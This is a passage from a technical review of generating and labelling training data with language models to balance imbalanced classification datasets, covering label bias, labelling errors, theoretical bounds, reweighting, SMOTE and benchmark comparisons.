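A team can set the number of examples per class in advance, but many projects let the generator choose the labels. If the generator writes a text and then labels it, the class sizes depend on what it tends to write. If it labels real texts, the class sizes depend on its mistakes. A quota for each class sets the counts, but the generator may fill the quota for a rare class with examples that are repetitive or belong to another class.

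### When the generator chooses the labels

The simplest approach is to request an example and its label together. *Self-Instruct* (2022), an early method in which a language model writes its own training tasks, found that for classification tasks the model then tended to write inputs that shared one label. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, presumably because most text is grammatical. For classification tasks, the method therefore had the model list the possible labels first and then write an input for each.

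Telling the model to pick labels at random doesn't work well either. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models had to choose one item from a set with equal probability, in a separate request each time. They favoured "up" when the order was left, right, up, down, fire, but "left" and "right" when it was up, down, left, right, fire. The favoured items were at or near the middle of the list both times, so the order in which a prompt lists the classes could affect how many examples each class gets.

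In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models never passed a statistical test of their samples when each value came from a separate request. They did better when they produced many values in one response, because they could adjust to the values already generated. A model can sample badly even when it can identify the correct probability. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B was good at identifying which coin-flip probability had produced a set of results, but its own flips were biased towards one side.

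This problem is easy to solve by drawing the label with a random number generator and putting it in the prompt. *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) recommends naming the label for this reason, but warns that a model given the label may leak it into the text. In a yes-or-no question task, the model put words such as "only" into questions whose answer was supposed to be "false". Rewriting the questions with the label hidden improved the results.

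In tabular data, the label is often another column, and the model may copy the class proportions of the records in the prompt. *EPIC* compared prompts that kept the original class proportions with prompts that held equal numbers from each class. With its compact table format, equal numbers raised the F1 score of a classifier trained on real and generated rows from 51 to 70 on a travel dataset, but lowered it from 88 to 85 on a medical dataset.

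### Why classification resists imbalanced examples

Evidence suggests that label imbalance among the examples in a prompt has little effect unless it is extreme. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, gave Llama 2 and Mistral models 197 classification tasks with two labels each. Every prompt contained eight labelled examples, and the share of the more frequent label ranged from 50% to 100%. Neither the models' performance nor their bias towards particular labels changed much until the rarer label had only one example or none.

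This result need not carry over to generation. When a model classifies a text *x* after reading examples *C*, Bayes' theorem splits its judgement into two parts:

$$P(y \mid x, C) \propto P(x \mid y, C)\, P(y \mid C)$$

Imbalanced examples mainly affect the last factor, and a clear text can outweigh that effect. Suppose the wording of a message favours "urgent" by 100 to 1. With four urgent examples out of eight, the probability of "urgent" is 99%. With one out of eight, it is still about 93%, so the model still answers "urgent". A generator that is free to choose the label has no text to offset the imbalance. If it follows the proportions in the examples, urgent messages make up 50% of its output with the first set and 12.5% with the second.

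A quota prevents that fall, but the model still has only one urgent message to imitate, compared with seven non-urgent ones. The tests by Reif and Schwartz don't measure this disadvantage, because a classifier never has to write an urgent message.

### When the generator labels real text

Uneven labelling errors change the class sizes. If a share π of the texts belongs to a class, and the model misses a fraction *m* of them and wrongly adds a fraction *f* of the others, the labelled share is

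$$q = \pi(1 - m) + (1 - \pi)f$$

The two kinds of error can cancel out. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that the model Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, exactly the true share. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the benign ones, so nearly a third of the tweets it labelled hateful were benign. The match also depends on the share of tweets that are hateful. With the same error rates and only 10% hateful tweets, Zephyr would label 28% as hateful, and three quarters of those labels would be wrong.

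Other models err mostly in one direction. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali social media posts, found that models often defaulted to labels such as "no", "neutral" or "other". On average, they missed 79.9% of the posts that people marked as hateful and 75.0% of those marked as sarcastic. The counts are small (46 hateful and 35 sarcastic posts), but errors like these would shrink classes that are already rare.

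Uneven errors can also create an imbalance where none existed. Rahman and Caragea (2025), in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, used language models to label texts from five datasets whose true classes were equal in size. These are the resulting counts:

| Dataset | Most frequent label | Least frequent label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 25,545 | 24,144 | 1.06 |
| IMDB film reviews | 12,303 | 10,685 | 1.15 |
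| Yahoo Answers | 63,659 | 31,465 | 2.02 |
| Amazon reviews | 62,213 | 30,759 | 2.02 |
| Yelp reviews | 67,796 | 32,420 | 2.09 |

Rahman and Caragea attribute the skew to prediction errors, and it is largest where the task is hard. A classifier trained on the full set of human labels has an error rate of about 6% on the first two datasets and between 25% and 36% on the other three. But a small imbalance ratio doesn't guarantee good labels, because errors that cancel out don't affect it.

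Uneven accuracy across classes appears in many datasets. Reif and Schwartz measured it on 279 tasks by dividing the standard deviation of each model's per-class accuracy by its overall accuracy. With eight examples in the prompt, the result for Llama 2 models was around 0.4. For a task with two equally large classes and 70% overall accuracy, that would mean 98% accuracy on one class and 42% on the other.

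### From uneven labels to classifiers

In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) tested how such labels affect a downstream classifier. They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on up to 5,000 real texts per dataset, labelled either by people or by one of two Qwen2.5 models (3 and 7 billion parameters) given three labelled examples in each prompt. They trained each classifier five times. Each cell in the table gives, as percentages, accuracy, macro F1 and the share of test predictions that stayed the same in all five runs.

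| Dataset | Human labels | 3B model's labels | 7B model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (balanced) | 93.8 / 93.8 / 90.0 | 93.3 / 93.3 / 89.7 | 93.0 / 92.9 / 86.6 |
| Products (slightly imbalanced) | 96.3 / 96.2 / 95.2 | 66.1 / 66.6 / 70.1 | 92.7 / 92.9 / 69.4 |
| Party manifestos (imbalanced) | 83.6 / 79.4 / 82.0 | 66.0 / 41.9 / 50.0 | 71.5 / 60.6 / 30.5 |
| Offensive tweets (highly imbalanced) | 91.1 / 75.2 / 88.5 | 86.9 / 65.2 / 47.4 | 83.9 / 56.5 / 77.5 |

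On the film reviews, training on generated labels lowered scores by less than one point. On the tweets, which the classifier had to sort into hate speech, merely offensive language and neither, the 7B model's labels reduced accuracy by 7 points but macro F1 by 19. The larger drop in macro F1 suggests that performance fell most on the rare classes. Lu and Smith read through the errors and confirmed that both the annotating model and the classifier trained on its labels did consistently worse on rare classes.

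The larger annotator did not reliably help. It nearly closed the gap on products, but on the tweets its labels gave a lower macro F1 than the smaller model's. Classifiers were also less stable when trained on model labels than on human labels. On the manifestos, 82% of predictions were the same across five random seeds with human labels, but only 30% with the 7B model's labels.

Lu and Smith explain these results by splitting the classifier's expected error into two parts:

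$$E\left[KL(P \,\|\, \hat{P})\right] \approx KL(P \,\|\, P_S) + E\left[KL(P_S \,\|\, \hat{P})\right]$$

*KL* measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *P* represents the true labels given the text, *P_S* the generator's labels and *P̂* the classifier's predictions. More training data can shrink the last term, which is the classifier's error in learning how the generator labels text, but not the term before it, which is the error in the generator's own labels. If the generator regularly labels hate speech as "offensive", a classifier trained on a million more of its labelled tweets will reproduce that mistake more closely.

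Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of difficulty, and both annotator models were small. A stronger model would make *P_S* more accurate and probably reduce the damage.

### When each class has a quota

A quota equalises the counts but doesn't change what the generator tends to write. *JAPAGEN* (2024) generated training sets for six Japanese tasks, including one on judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and its generator had difficulty writing unacceptable sentences. When the generator can choose labels freely, as in *Self-Instruct*, this difficulty leads to too few ungrammatical examples. A quota instead leads it to produce grammatical sentences labelled "unacceptable", which replaces the imbalance with label errors.

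A model's tendency to avoid writing harmful content can have a similar effect. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes generated abusive content that reflected this tendency for some categories of harm. A team that asks for 1,000 examples of such a category may get refusals or text too mild to belong in it.

How often generated examples have the wrong label depends on the task. In Proebsting and Poliak's study, few of the sentence pairs GPT-4 generated were mislabelled. In *Utilizing Large Language Models to Generate Synthetic Data* (2024), an expert checked generated descriptions of behaviour associated with autism. The requested label was correct for 83% of them and wrong for 7%, and the other 10% needed additional labels.

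Generated examples within a class can also lack variety. In *JAPAGEN*, texts generated for a COVID-19 task matched their labels but repeatedly mentioned washing hands and wearing masks. *Large Language Models for Imbalanced Classification* (Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in tabular data. A team that wants 1,000 rows for people with high incomes typically sends the prompt "Income is ≥200K" 1,000 times and gets similar rows. Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues also note that these rows may resemble the majority class despite the label in the prompt, because the model learned mostly from majority records.

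Nguyen and colleagues varied the prompts by adding one randomly chosen feature, such as education level. With a small generator trained on both classes, this lowered the average F1 over ten datasets from 0.68 to 0.67. With a generator trained only on minority records and interpolations between them, it raised the average from 0.74 to 0.80. This may be because variety helps only if the varied rows still belong to the minority class.

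Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, compares 11 augmentation methods on seven text datasets and also attributes the poor results of generated data to examples that belong to the wrong class. Texts that Llama 3.1 8B wrote from the class label alone were about two to four times as long as the real texts, and on maps of sentence meanings they formed one or two dense clusters away from them. The evidence for Inoshita's explanation is indirect, since it rests on these maps and on the classifiers' scores.

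### Nominal and effective class size

The nominal size of a class is the number of examples with its label. Its effective size is the number of correct, sufficiently different examples that would teach a classifier as much as those examples do.

Suppose a larger clinic has 1,100 non-urgent messages and 100 urgent ones, and a generator writes 1,000 more urgent messages to balance them. Of the new messages, 20% describe nothing urgent, and 30% nearly duplicate another message in the set and add no information. Then 800 of the new messages have the right label, and 560 of those are also distinct if the two defects are independent.

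| | Non-urgent | Urgent | Imbalance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real messages | 1,100 | 100 | 11 |
| With 1,000 generated messages | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1 |
| Without the 200 mislabelled ones | 1,100 | 900 | 1.2 |
| Without the 240 remaining near-duplicates | 1,100 | 660 | 1.7 |

The number of good messages left would be between 500, if no message had both defects, and 700, if every mislabelled message were also a near-duplicate. Either way, the generated data has reduced the imbalance but not removed it.

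Near-duplicates act much like the copies made by random oversampling, so they waste effort but may do little harm. In Inoshita's comparison, one of the strongest methods mostly reused real examples, and only about 60% of the texts it added were unique.

The harm from mislabelled messages depends on how they are distributed across topics. If the 200 messages were spread evenly over the non-urgent topics, the 1,100 correctly labelled ones would outnumber them. But if all 200 are about mild side effects of a drug, and the clinic has only 150 real non-urgent messages on that topic, most of the training examples about mild side effects will be labelled "urgent". The classifier will then raise false alarms when patients report mild side effects.

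Even the figure of 660 is generous, because distinct messages can tell much the same story. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of similarity with the design effect:

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)r}$$

Here *n* messages fall into groups of *m* that share a storyline, and *r* is the correlation between messages in the same group. If the 560 good messages consist of 56 storylines with ten messages each, and *r* is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 102 independent messages. Adding the 100 real urgent messages would give the urgent class an effective size of about 200. The formula strictly applies only to estimating an average, so it is only a guide for a classifier. There is also repetition among the real non-urgent messages.

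The design effect also assumes that the storylines match what real patients write. Inoshita's hardest dataset shows what can happen when generated examples don't match real ones. It has 28 emotions, and the largest class is 528 times the size of the smallest. Generating from the label alone pushed the added examples towards equal class sizes, or about 180 per emotion if the 5,000 were spread evenly. The resulting classifiers still had an F1 of zero on six rare emotions, including grief, pride and relief, in all five runs. Methods that didn't use a language model also scored zero on these six, and two methods that generated text in more elaborate ways only occasionally did better.

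## When should balancing a training set with generated examples help, and when should it hurt?

Balancing a dataset with generated examples gives the minority class more weight in training, which usually raises recall on that class. But the classifier then learns the class mostly from generated examples, which can hurt its performance if they differ from real ones.

### An example with one feature

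Suppose the clinic describes each patient message by a single score. The scores of non-urgent messages follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, written N(1,1), and those of urgent messages follow N(−1,1). There are nine non-urgent messages for each urgent one. The classifier estimates the mean of each class, assumes that both variances are 1, and labels a message urgent if its score falls below the point where both labels are equally probable. There is enough data that sampling error doesn't matter.

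With real data alone, the odds that a message with score *x* is urgent are

$$\frac{1}{9} \cdot \frac{e^{-(x+1)^2/2}}{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}} = \frac{e^{-2x}}{9}$$

The odds equal 1 at *x* = −(ln 9)/2, or about −1.10. This boundary is below the average urgent score, so the classifier finds only 46% of urgent messages. Even so, no other boundary would give fewer total errors. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) gives a general formula for the miss rate of the best possible classifier in this setting, and it gives the same result, a miss rate of 54%.

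To balance the classes, a generator has to write eight urgent messages for every real one. If their scores follow N(−1,1) exactly, the boundary moves to 0, halfway between the two means, and recall rises to 84%. But suppose the generator favours textbook emergencies, with an average score of −1.5. The mean of the mixed urgent class is then

$$\tfrac{1}{9}(-1) + \tfrac{8}{9}(-1.5) \approx -1.44$$

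The boundary moves to −0.22, and recall is 78%. In general, if the generated scores are too low by δ, the boundary is at −ρδ/2, where ρ is the synthetic share, here 8/9. When δ reaches (ln 9)/ρ, or about 2.5, the boundary is back at −1.10 and the whole benefit is lost.

| Urgent training examples | Boundary | Recall, urgent | Recall, non-urgent | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | −1.10 | 46% | 98% | 72.1% |
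| Real + generated, mean −1 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84.1% |
| Real + generated, mean −1.5 | −0.22 | 78% | 89% | 83.5% |
| Real + generated, mean −3.47 | −1.10 | 46% | 98% | 72.1% |

The generated examples can be quite inaccurate here and still help, because the classifier trained on real data does so badly on urgent messages. A shift of 2.5 is larger than the distance between the two classes.

The direction of the shift also matters. If the generated scores average −0.5, the two classes swap recall figures, with 89% on urgent messages and 78% on the others. A team that measured only recall on urgent messages would think this generator better than a perfect one, although it misses fewer urgent messages only by raising more false alarms.

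### The bound for two classes

Nakada, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Synthetic Oversampling and Augmentation*, the revised version of the 2024 paper *Synthetic Oversampling*, extend this reasoning to many kinds of classifier. They start from the group risk, which is the average loss on one group, and the balanced risk, which averages the group risks with equal weight:

$$R^{(g)}(\theta) = E\left[\ell(\theta; x^{(g)}, y^{(g)})\right], \qquad R_{bal}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g} R^{(g)}(\theta)$$

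Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, ℓ is the loss on one example and |*G*| is the number of groups. A group can be a class or a combination of label and attribute, such as urgent messages from older patients. The ideal parameters, θ_bal, have the lowest balanced risk. Oversampling every group up to the size of the largest gives θ̂_ovs instead, and the synthetic share of group *g* is

$$\rho_g = \frac{n_{max} - n_g}{n_{max}}$$

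Nakada and colleagues call this quantity, ρ, the imbalance ratio. If the largest class is *r* times the size of the smallest, ρ for the smallest is 1 − 1/*r*.

They measure the distribution gap through the loss. *B^(g)*(θ) is the average loss on generated examples of group *g* minus the average loss on real ones. What matters is its gradient, ∇*B^(g)*, because this is the pull that generated examples exert on the parameters beyond what real examples would exert. With *n*₀ minority and *n*₁ majority examples, the bound is

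$$\max_y R^{(y)}(\hat\theta_{ovs}) - \max_y R^{(y)}(\theta_{bal}) \le \frac{n_1 - n_0}{2 n_1} \max_y |b_y| + O_p\left(\frac{v_0 + v_1}{\sqrt{n_1}} + \|\nabla B^{(0)}\|^2 + \|\nabla^2 B^{(0)}\|^2\right)$$

$$b_y = \nabla R^{(y)\top} \left(\nabla^2 R_{bal}\right)^{-1} \nabla B^{(0)}$$

The left side is the worst-class excess risk, which is the classifier's risk on its worst class minus the ideal classifier's risk on its own worst class. It is at most the sum of a coefficient times a distribution-gap term, sampling error, and higher-order terms in the gap. In the sampling error, *v*₀ and *v*₁ reflect how much the loss gradients vary.

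The gap term *b_y* is the product of three factors. The gradient on the right measures how strongly the generated examples pull on the classifier's parameters. The inverse of the curvature converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is larger where the balanced risk is flat. The gradient on the left converts that change into extra loss for class *y*. A difference between generated and real examples therefore matters only if it affects the classifier. In the example, the wrong variance in the generated scores would not have moved the boundary, because that classifier uses only the means.

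Balancing 9,000 majority and 1,000 minority examples takes 8,000 generated ones, so the coefficient is 8,000/18,000, or 0.44. This is half the synthetic share of the minority class, because the balanced risk gives each class a weight of one half. In the example, the boundary moved by 0.44 times the shift of 0.5.

More real majority data reduces the sampling error but not the gap term, since non-urgent messages don't show what urgent ones look like. The gap term's coefficient rises slightly, to 0.495 with 99,000 majority examples, because more of the balanced minority class has to come from the generator. At that ratio, recall in the example falls from 78% to 77% with the flawed generator and from 46% to 10% with real data alone. Balancing therefore helps more when the imbalance is more severe, even with an imperfect generator.

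Nakada and colleagues derive a similar result for contextual bias. In their setting, two combinations of label and attribute are common and the other two are rare, so the attribute appears to predict the label. Generating examples of the rare combinations removes this false association, but only to the extent that those examples resemble real ones.

### Adding generated examples to every class

A team can go further and add *N* more generated examples to each class after balancing. Nakada and colleagues give these extra examples a total weight of α in the training loss and the balanced dataset a weight of 1 − α. Leaving out constants and the variability of the gradients, the excess balanced risk for two classes is of the order

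$$\sum_g \left[(1-\alpha)\rho_g + \alpha\right]\left(\|\nabla B^{(g)}\|^2 + \|\nabla^2 B^{(g)}\|^3\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{n_1} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2N}$$

Only the last term shrinks as *N* grows, so the benefit of generating more examples levels off. With α at 1/3, the value used in the experiments, and a very large *N*, the sampling terms fall to 4/9 of their original size. At a ratio of 9 to 1, the weight on the minority class's gap rises only from 0.89 to 0.93, but the weight on the majority class's gap rises from zero to 0.33 because that class previously had no generated examples. Augmenting every class therefore makes sense when sampling error is the main problem and the generator imitates both classes well.

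The gap is squared in this formula but not in the worst-class bound. Balanced risk is at its minimum at θ_bal, so a small shift away from that point barely changes it, but the same shift can help one class at the other's expense. In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowered balanced accuracy by only 0.6 points but urgent recall by 6, so an average over classes can hide most of the loss in one class.

### What reweighting already achieves

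In the example, giving each real urgent message a weight of 9 also moves the boundary to 0 and raises recall to 84%. It needs no generator and has no distribution gap. Xia and Klusowski describe another route, which leaves training alone and corrects the predicted probability *p* afterwards:

$$p_{bal} = \frac{\pi_0}{\pi_0 + \pi_1(1/p - 1)}$$

Here π₀ and π₁ are the majority and minority shares of the real data. When the ratio is 9 to 1, the correction changes a predicted minority-class probability of 10% to 50%, which is equivalent to lowering the classification threshold from 50% to 10%. The correction can magnify errors in small probabilities, and its error bound is worse than the bound for rebalancing when the minority class is very rare.

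Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, separate what oversampling shares with reweighting from what it adds. Suppose the real minority class has density *f*₁ and share π₁, and a team adds generated examples with density *g* and total weight *w*. This multiplies the odds that an ideal classifier gives the minority label by

$$\frac{\pi_1 f_1(x) + w\,g(x)}{\pi_1 f_1(x)} = \left(1 + \frac{w}{\pi_1}\right) D(x)$$

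The constant factor is exactly what a class weight would contribute. The other factor, *D*(*x*), is the density of the combined real and generated minority class divided by the density of the real minority class. This distortion varies from one example to another and equals 1 everywhere only if the generator matches the real minority class perfectly. Adjusting the threshold can undo the constant factor but not the distortion. Their audit of 91 oversampling methods, none of them based on a language model, found no reliable gain over the best of three baselines that need little computation.

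Adjusting the decision threshold isn't enough when imbalance makes a classifier rank examples poorly. Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, study how well a classifier ranks examples by how likely they are to be in the minority class. If the classifier's form suits the data, imbalance changes its probabilities but not the ideal ranking, so balancing can help only by reducing sampling error. If the form is too restrictive, severe imbalance can make the classifier learn a poor ranking, and giving the minority class more influence can correct this. Class weights on real data provide the same influence, so this is a stronger argument for balancing than for generating examples.

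### How generated examples can beat reweighting

Reweighting magnifies the peculiarities of the few real examples. If the clinic has only ten urgent messages and three happen to mention a dog, a weight of 90 on each message makes dogs look like a sign of an emergency. Generated examples can improve on reweighting by reducing this sampling error, but only if they contain information that the real examples lack.

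The one-feature example can show how much sampling error would justify a given gap. Suppose now that there are only *n* real urgent messages, while the majority mean is known exactly. Reweighting relies on the average of the *n* real scores, which has an expected squared error of 1/*n*. Adding 8*n* independent generated scores whose mean is off by δ gives

$$\frac{1}{9n} + \left(\frac{8}{9}\right)^2 \delta^2$$

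The sampling error falls to a ninth, but the gap adds a bias that doesn't depend on *n*. The generated scores reduce the total error only if *n* is below 1.125/δ²:

| Shift in the generated mean (standard deviations) | Largest number of real examples at which generating beats reweighting |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 112 |
| 0.05 | 450 |

The earlier flawed generator, with its shift of 0.5, looked useful compared with training on unbalanced data, but compared with reweighting it helps only a team with almost no real urgent messages. A smaller synthetic share would loosen the limits, though choosing that share well is a separate problem.

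Real messages have many features, which leaves more room for a generator. With *d* independent features and a total shift of the same length, the limits in the table are *d* times as high, because the real examples have more to pin down. Ma and colleagues describe the same trade-off for classifiers in general:

$$\text{error}_{real} \approx C\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity}}{n}}, \qquad \text{error}_{augmented} \approx C\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity}}{n + \tilde n}} + C\varepsilon$$

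Here *n* is the total number of real examples, *ñ* the number of generated ones, ε the distribution gap, and complexity a measure of how flexible the classifier is. A large neural network trained on little data can gain the most from generated examples. A simple model with plenty of data has little sampling error to remove, so the distribution gap has the larger effect.

The table assumes that the generator learned what urgent messages look like from data outside the clinic's. A generator that only imitates the *n* real messages also copies their sampling error, including the error involving dogs, so adding its output doesn't remove that error. Hassanat and colleagues allow that a generator could help if it adds real information about the minority class from elsewhere, such as another dataset or a model of the underlying mechanism. A language model trained on medical textbooks could add such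 information, but testing is needed to find out whether it adds enough for a particular class.

### Whether the gap shrinks with more seeds

Nakada and colleagues' bounds assume that the distribution gap shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. If the gap stays large, the formulas no longer apply, because they approximate the effect of a small disturbance around θ_bal.

They support the assumption with a theorem about transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The transformer receives *n* real records, called seed data, in its prompt and generates new ones. Under certain conditions, there is a transformer whose output distribution approaches that of the real data exponentially fast as *n* grows.

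The theorem's conditions are demanding. The transformer must already encode a finite list of possible subjects and a finite list of possible rules linking features to labels, and the real data must follow one combination from these lists. The candidates must also differ clearly from each other. The seeds are then needed only to identify the right combination, so a modest number is enough. The theorem also proves only that a suitable transformer exists, not that training would produce one or that GPT-4 is one.

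The assumption is least plausible for a rare class with few seeds. A clinic can collect another 10,000 prescription requests without gaining any stroke messages, so the dataset grows but the generator gets no new information about strokes. An unusual class is also less likely to be among those the model has already learned. The theory also assumes that the generated and real examples are independent. Nakada and colleagues suggest using some real examples as seeds and others for training, but splitting 20 stroke messages this way would leave very few for each use.

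The experiments by Recasens and colleagues also give reason for doubt, since the rows Qwen-70B generated were heavily skewed even with 80 real records in the prompt.

*Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (2025) proposes a correction for persistent differences between generated and real examples. The method estimates the generator's bias on the majority class, where real examples are plentiful, and uses that estimate to correct for bias in the minority class. The remaining error depends on how much the biases on the two classes differ. The correction would suit a generator that makes all messages too formal, but not one that makes mistakes only in messages about strokes.

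### The contrast with SMOTE

SMOTE makes its new points from real minority examples, so its gap shrinks as their number grows, without any assumption about prior knowledge. Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, proved a bound on how far the average loss on SMOTE's points can be from the true average for the minority class. With *n*₀ real minority examples, *d* features and *k* neighbours, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is of the order

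$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}} + \left(\frac{k}{n_0}\right)^{1/d}$$

Generating more synthetic examples doesn't reduce either term, because both depend on the number of real examples. The right-hand term reflects the distance between neighbours and shrinks very slowly when there are many features. Ten times as many real examples cut it by 68% with two features, but by only 21% with ten. The proof requires that the minority class has no very sparse regions and that the loss changes smoothly with the features. The second condition rules out decision trees.

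Xia and Klusowski reach a similar bound for SMOTE without the assumption about sparse regions. They also show that the slow term doesn't appear when minority examples are simply copied. In their simulations with logistic regression and a 9 to 1 class ratio, SMOTE had a larger excess risk than copying in almost every case, and the gap grew with the number of features.

These are upper bounds, so they cannot prove that SMOTE must do worse on a given dataset, but they suggest when a language model would have the advantage. With few real examples and many features, SMOTE's neighbours are far apart, and a language model with good outside knowledge may generate examples closer to the true distribution. As real examples accumulate, the errors of copying and SMOTE keep falling, while a language model's error may level off because its prior differs from the true distribution.

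### The experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-4

Nakada and colleagues tested their approach by fine-tuning a small version of GPT-2 on tables. They used one simulated dataset and three real ones. The tasks in the real datasets were to predict a person's gender from facial features, whether a diabetes patient would be readmitted to hospital, and whether a person's income exceeded $50,000. The classifier, XGBoost, which is based on decision trees, received 100 real minority rows and up to 1,000 majority rows.

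The table gives the balanced cross-entropy loss at a ratio of 6 to 1, with the loss on the minority class after the slash. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so lower is better. The last column gives the losses after balancing and then adding 600 more generated rows to each class.

| Dataset | Real only | Copying | SMOTE | GPT-2, minority only | GPT-2, both classes |
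|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1.357 / 2.574 | 1.330 / 2.441 | 1.222 / 2.180 | 0.738 / 0.817 | 0.673 / 0.728 |
| Gender | 0.147 / 0.261 | 0.143 / 0.238 | 0.150 / 0.252 | 0.099 / 0.138 | 0.098 / 0.133 |
| Readmission | 1.897 / 3.697 | 1.827 / 3.508 | 1.807 / 3.432 | 1.084 / 1.454 | 0.942 / 1.278 |
| Income | 1.149 / 2.189 | 1.080 / 1.987 | 1.036 / 1.888 | 0.604 / 0.765 | 0.557 / 0.722 |

GPT-2's rows produced the lowest losses on all four datasets, and the gains were far larger than the variation between repetitions. When Nakada and colleagues increased the number of extra rows per class from 400 to 3,600, the losses kept falling at roughly the rate the theory predicts, but they stayed above those of classifiers trained on all the original data.

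But a classifier that gave every row a probability of 50% would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.693. Even the best method had a higher loss than that on readmission, and only a slightly lower one on the simulated data. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the improvement may come largely from making an overconfident classifier's predictions less extreme. These losses don't measure how many more minority cases the classifier would find.

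The comparison also favoured GPT-2, because Nakada and colleagues fine-tuned it on the whole training set, which is about 34,000 rows for the income data. Copying and SMOTE used only the 100 minority rows given to the classifier. The generated rows could therefore contain information from thousands of other real rows. This shows that outside knowledge helps, but a team with only 100 minority rows doesn't have such a generator.

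A further test addressed part of this problem by fine-tuning GPT-2 on just 200 rows, 100 from each class, and GPT-2 still beat the alternatives. But the researchers drew those rows either from the whole training set or deliberately from rows that the classifier did not have. So GPT-2 contributed information from up to 100 extra minority rows, which would have helped copying and SMOTE too.

The GPT-4 experiments used prompting without fine-tuning, which is closer to how teams use language models now. Each prompt contained ten seed rows per class, and the classifier had ten real minority rows and 40 majority rows. Adding as many generated rows as there were real ones reduced the error rate from 9.1% to 7.5% on the gender data and from 23.9% to 21.0% on the diabetes data. Two other kinds of neural generator made the results worse on both datasets. The gender result is weak because there were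 only five repetitions and the reported variation around the starting error was 5.5 points.

Memorization may also help explain the diabetes result. The sample prompt lists pregnancies, blood glucose and body mass index, the columns of the Pima diabetes dataset, a standard teaching example that GPT-4 may have seen in training. Remembered records could then have improved the generated rows, but GPT-4 would have no such records for a clinic's private messages.

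## Does generating extra examples of rare classes improve classifiers?

Adding generated examples usually improves a classifier trained on imbalanced data, but repeating or lightly editing the real examples often helps as much or more. The broadest text comparison here is Inoshita's benchmark of 11 augmentation methods on seven English datasets, with imbalance ratios from 1.1 to 528. For each dataset, Inoshita trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 5,000 real texts and about 5,000 added ones, using five random seeds.

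Four of the methods do not use a large language model. EDA randomly replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words, while AEDA only inserts punctuation marks. Back-translation translates each text into German and back. EmbSMOTE adapts SMOTE to text. It interpolates between numerical representations of two texts from the same class, then finds the real text in that class that is closest to the new point and adds a copy of it.

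Six methods prompt Llama 3.1 8B in different ways. AugGPT, for example, gives the model several texts from a class and prompts it for another, while LLM2LLM prompts it for variations on texts that a classifier gets wrong. CIEGAD, which Inoshita helped to develop, sorts each class into clusters, prompts the model for texts that fall inside or outside a cluster, and uses the model to grade the results. The eleventh method, VoidGen, is an experiment by Inoshita that steers the generator towards regions of each class with few examples.

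The table gives macro F1 on the four imbalanced datasets, with the range from worst to best for the six language-model methods.

| | Emo (6 emotions) | GoEmotions-13 | TREC (6 question types) | GoEmotions-28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance ratio | 9.5 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 528 |
| No augmentation | 0.801 | 0.460 | 0.903 | 0.182 |
| AEDA (punctuation) | 0.869 | 0.596 | 0.954 | 0.284 |
| Back-translation | 0.850 | 0.595 | 0.961 | 0.277 |
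| EmbSMOTE | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.958 | 0.292 |
| Six language-model methods | 0.815–0.832 | 0.521–0.560 | 0.931–0.955 | 0.203–0.257 |

All six language-model methods beat the unaugmented classifier on these datasets, but none matched EmbSMOTE. VoidGen had the highest score on TREC (0.964), but four of its five runs on GoEmotions-28 crashed. On the three nearly balanced datasets, the choice of method made little difference, as scores on each dataset differed by at most 0.011.

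The scores don't support Inoshita's claim that the deficit of the language-model methods grows steadily with the imbalance. CIEGAD trails EmbSMOTE by 0.039 on Emo, 0.076 on GoEmotions-13, 0.003 on TREC and 0.063 on GoEmotions-28. TREC has almost the same imbalance ratio as GoEmotions-13, but its classes are much easier to tell apart, so the difficulty of the task may matter as much as the ratio.

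### Rare, middle-sized and common classes

CIEGAD and VoidGen occasionally reached F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.33 on the six rare emotions in GoEmotions-28 that most methods never detected. These scores barely raise macro F1, because an F1 of 0.33 on one of the 28 emotions adds only 0.012. Inoshita had no per-class predictions for AugGPT or simple paraphrasing, so how well those two did on the rarest emotions is unknown.

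Emotions with at least 250 real examples didn't need generated ones. Every method scored between 0.62 and 0.90 on them, and the top three were within 0.01 of each other. The methods differed mostly on emotions with 20 to 250 real examples. If the whole gap between EmbSMOTE and CIEGAD came from these roughly 17 emotions, it would average about 0.10 per emotion.

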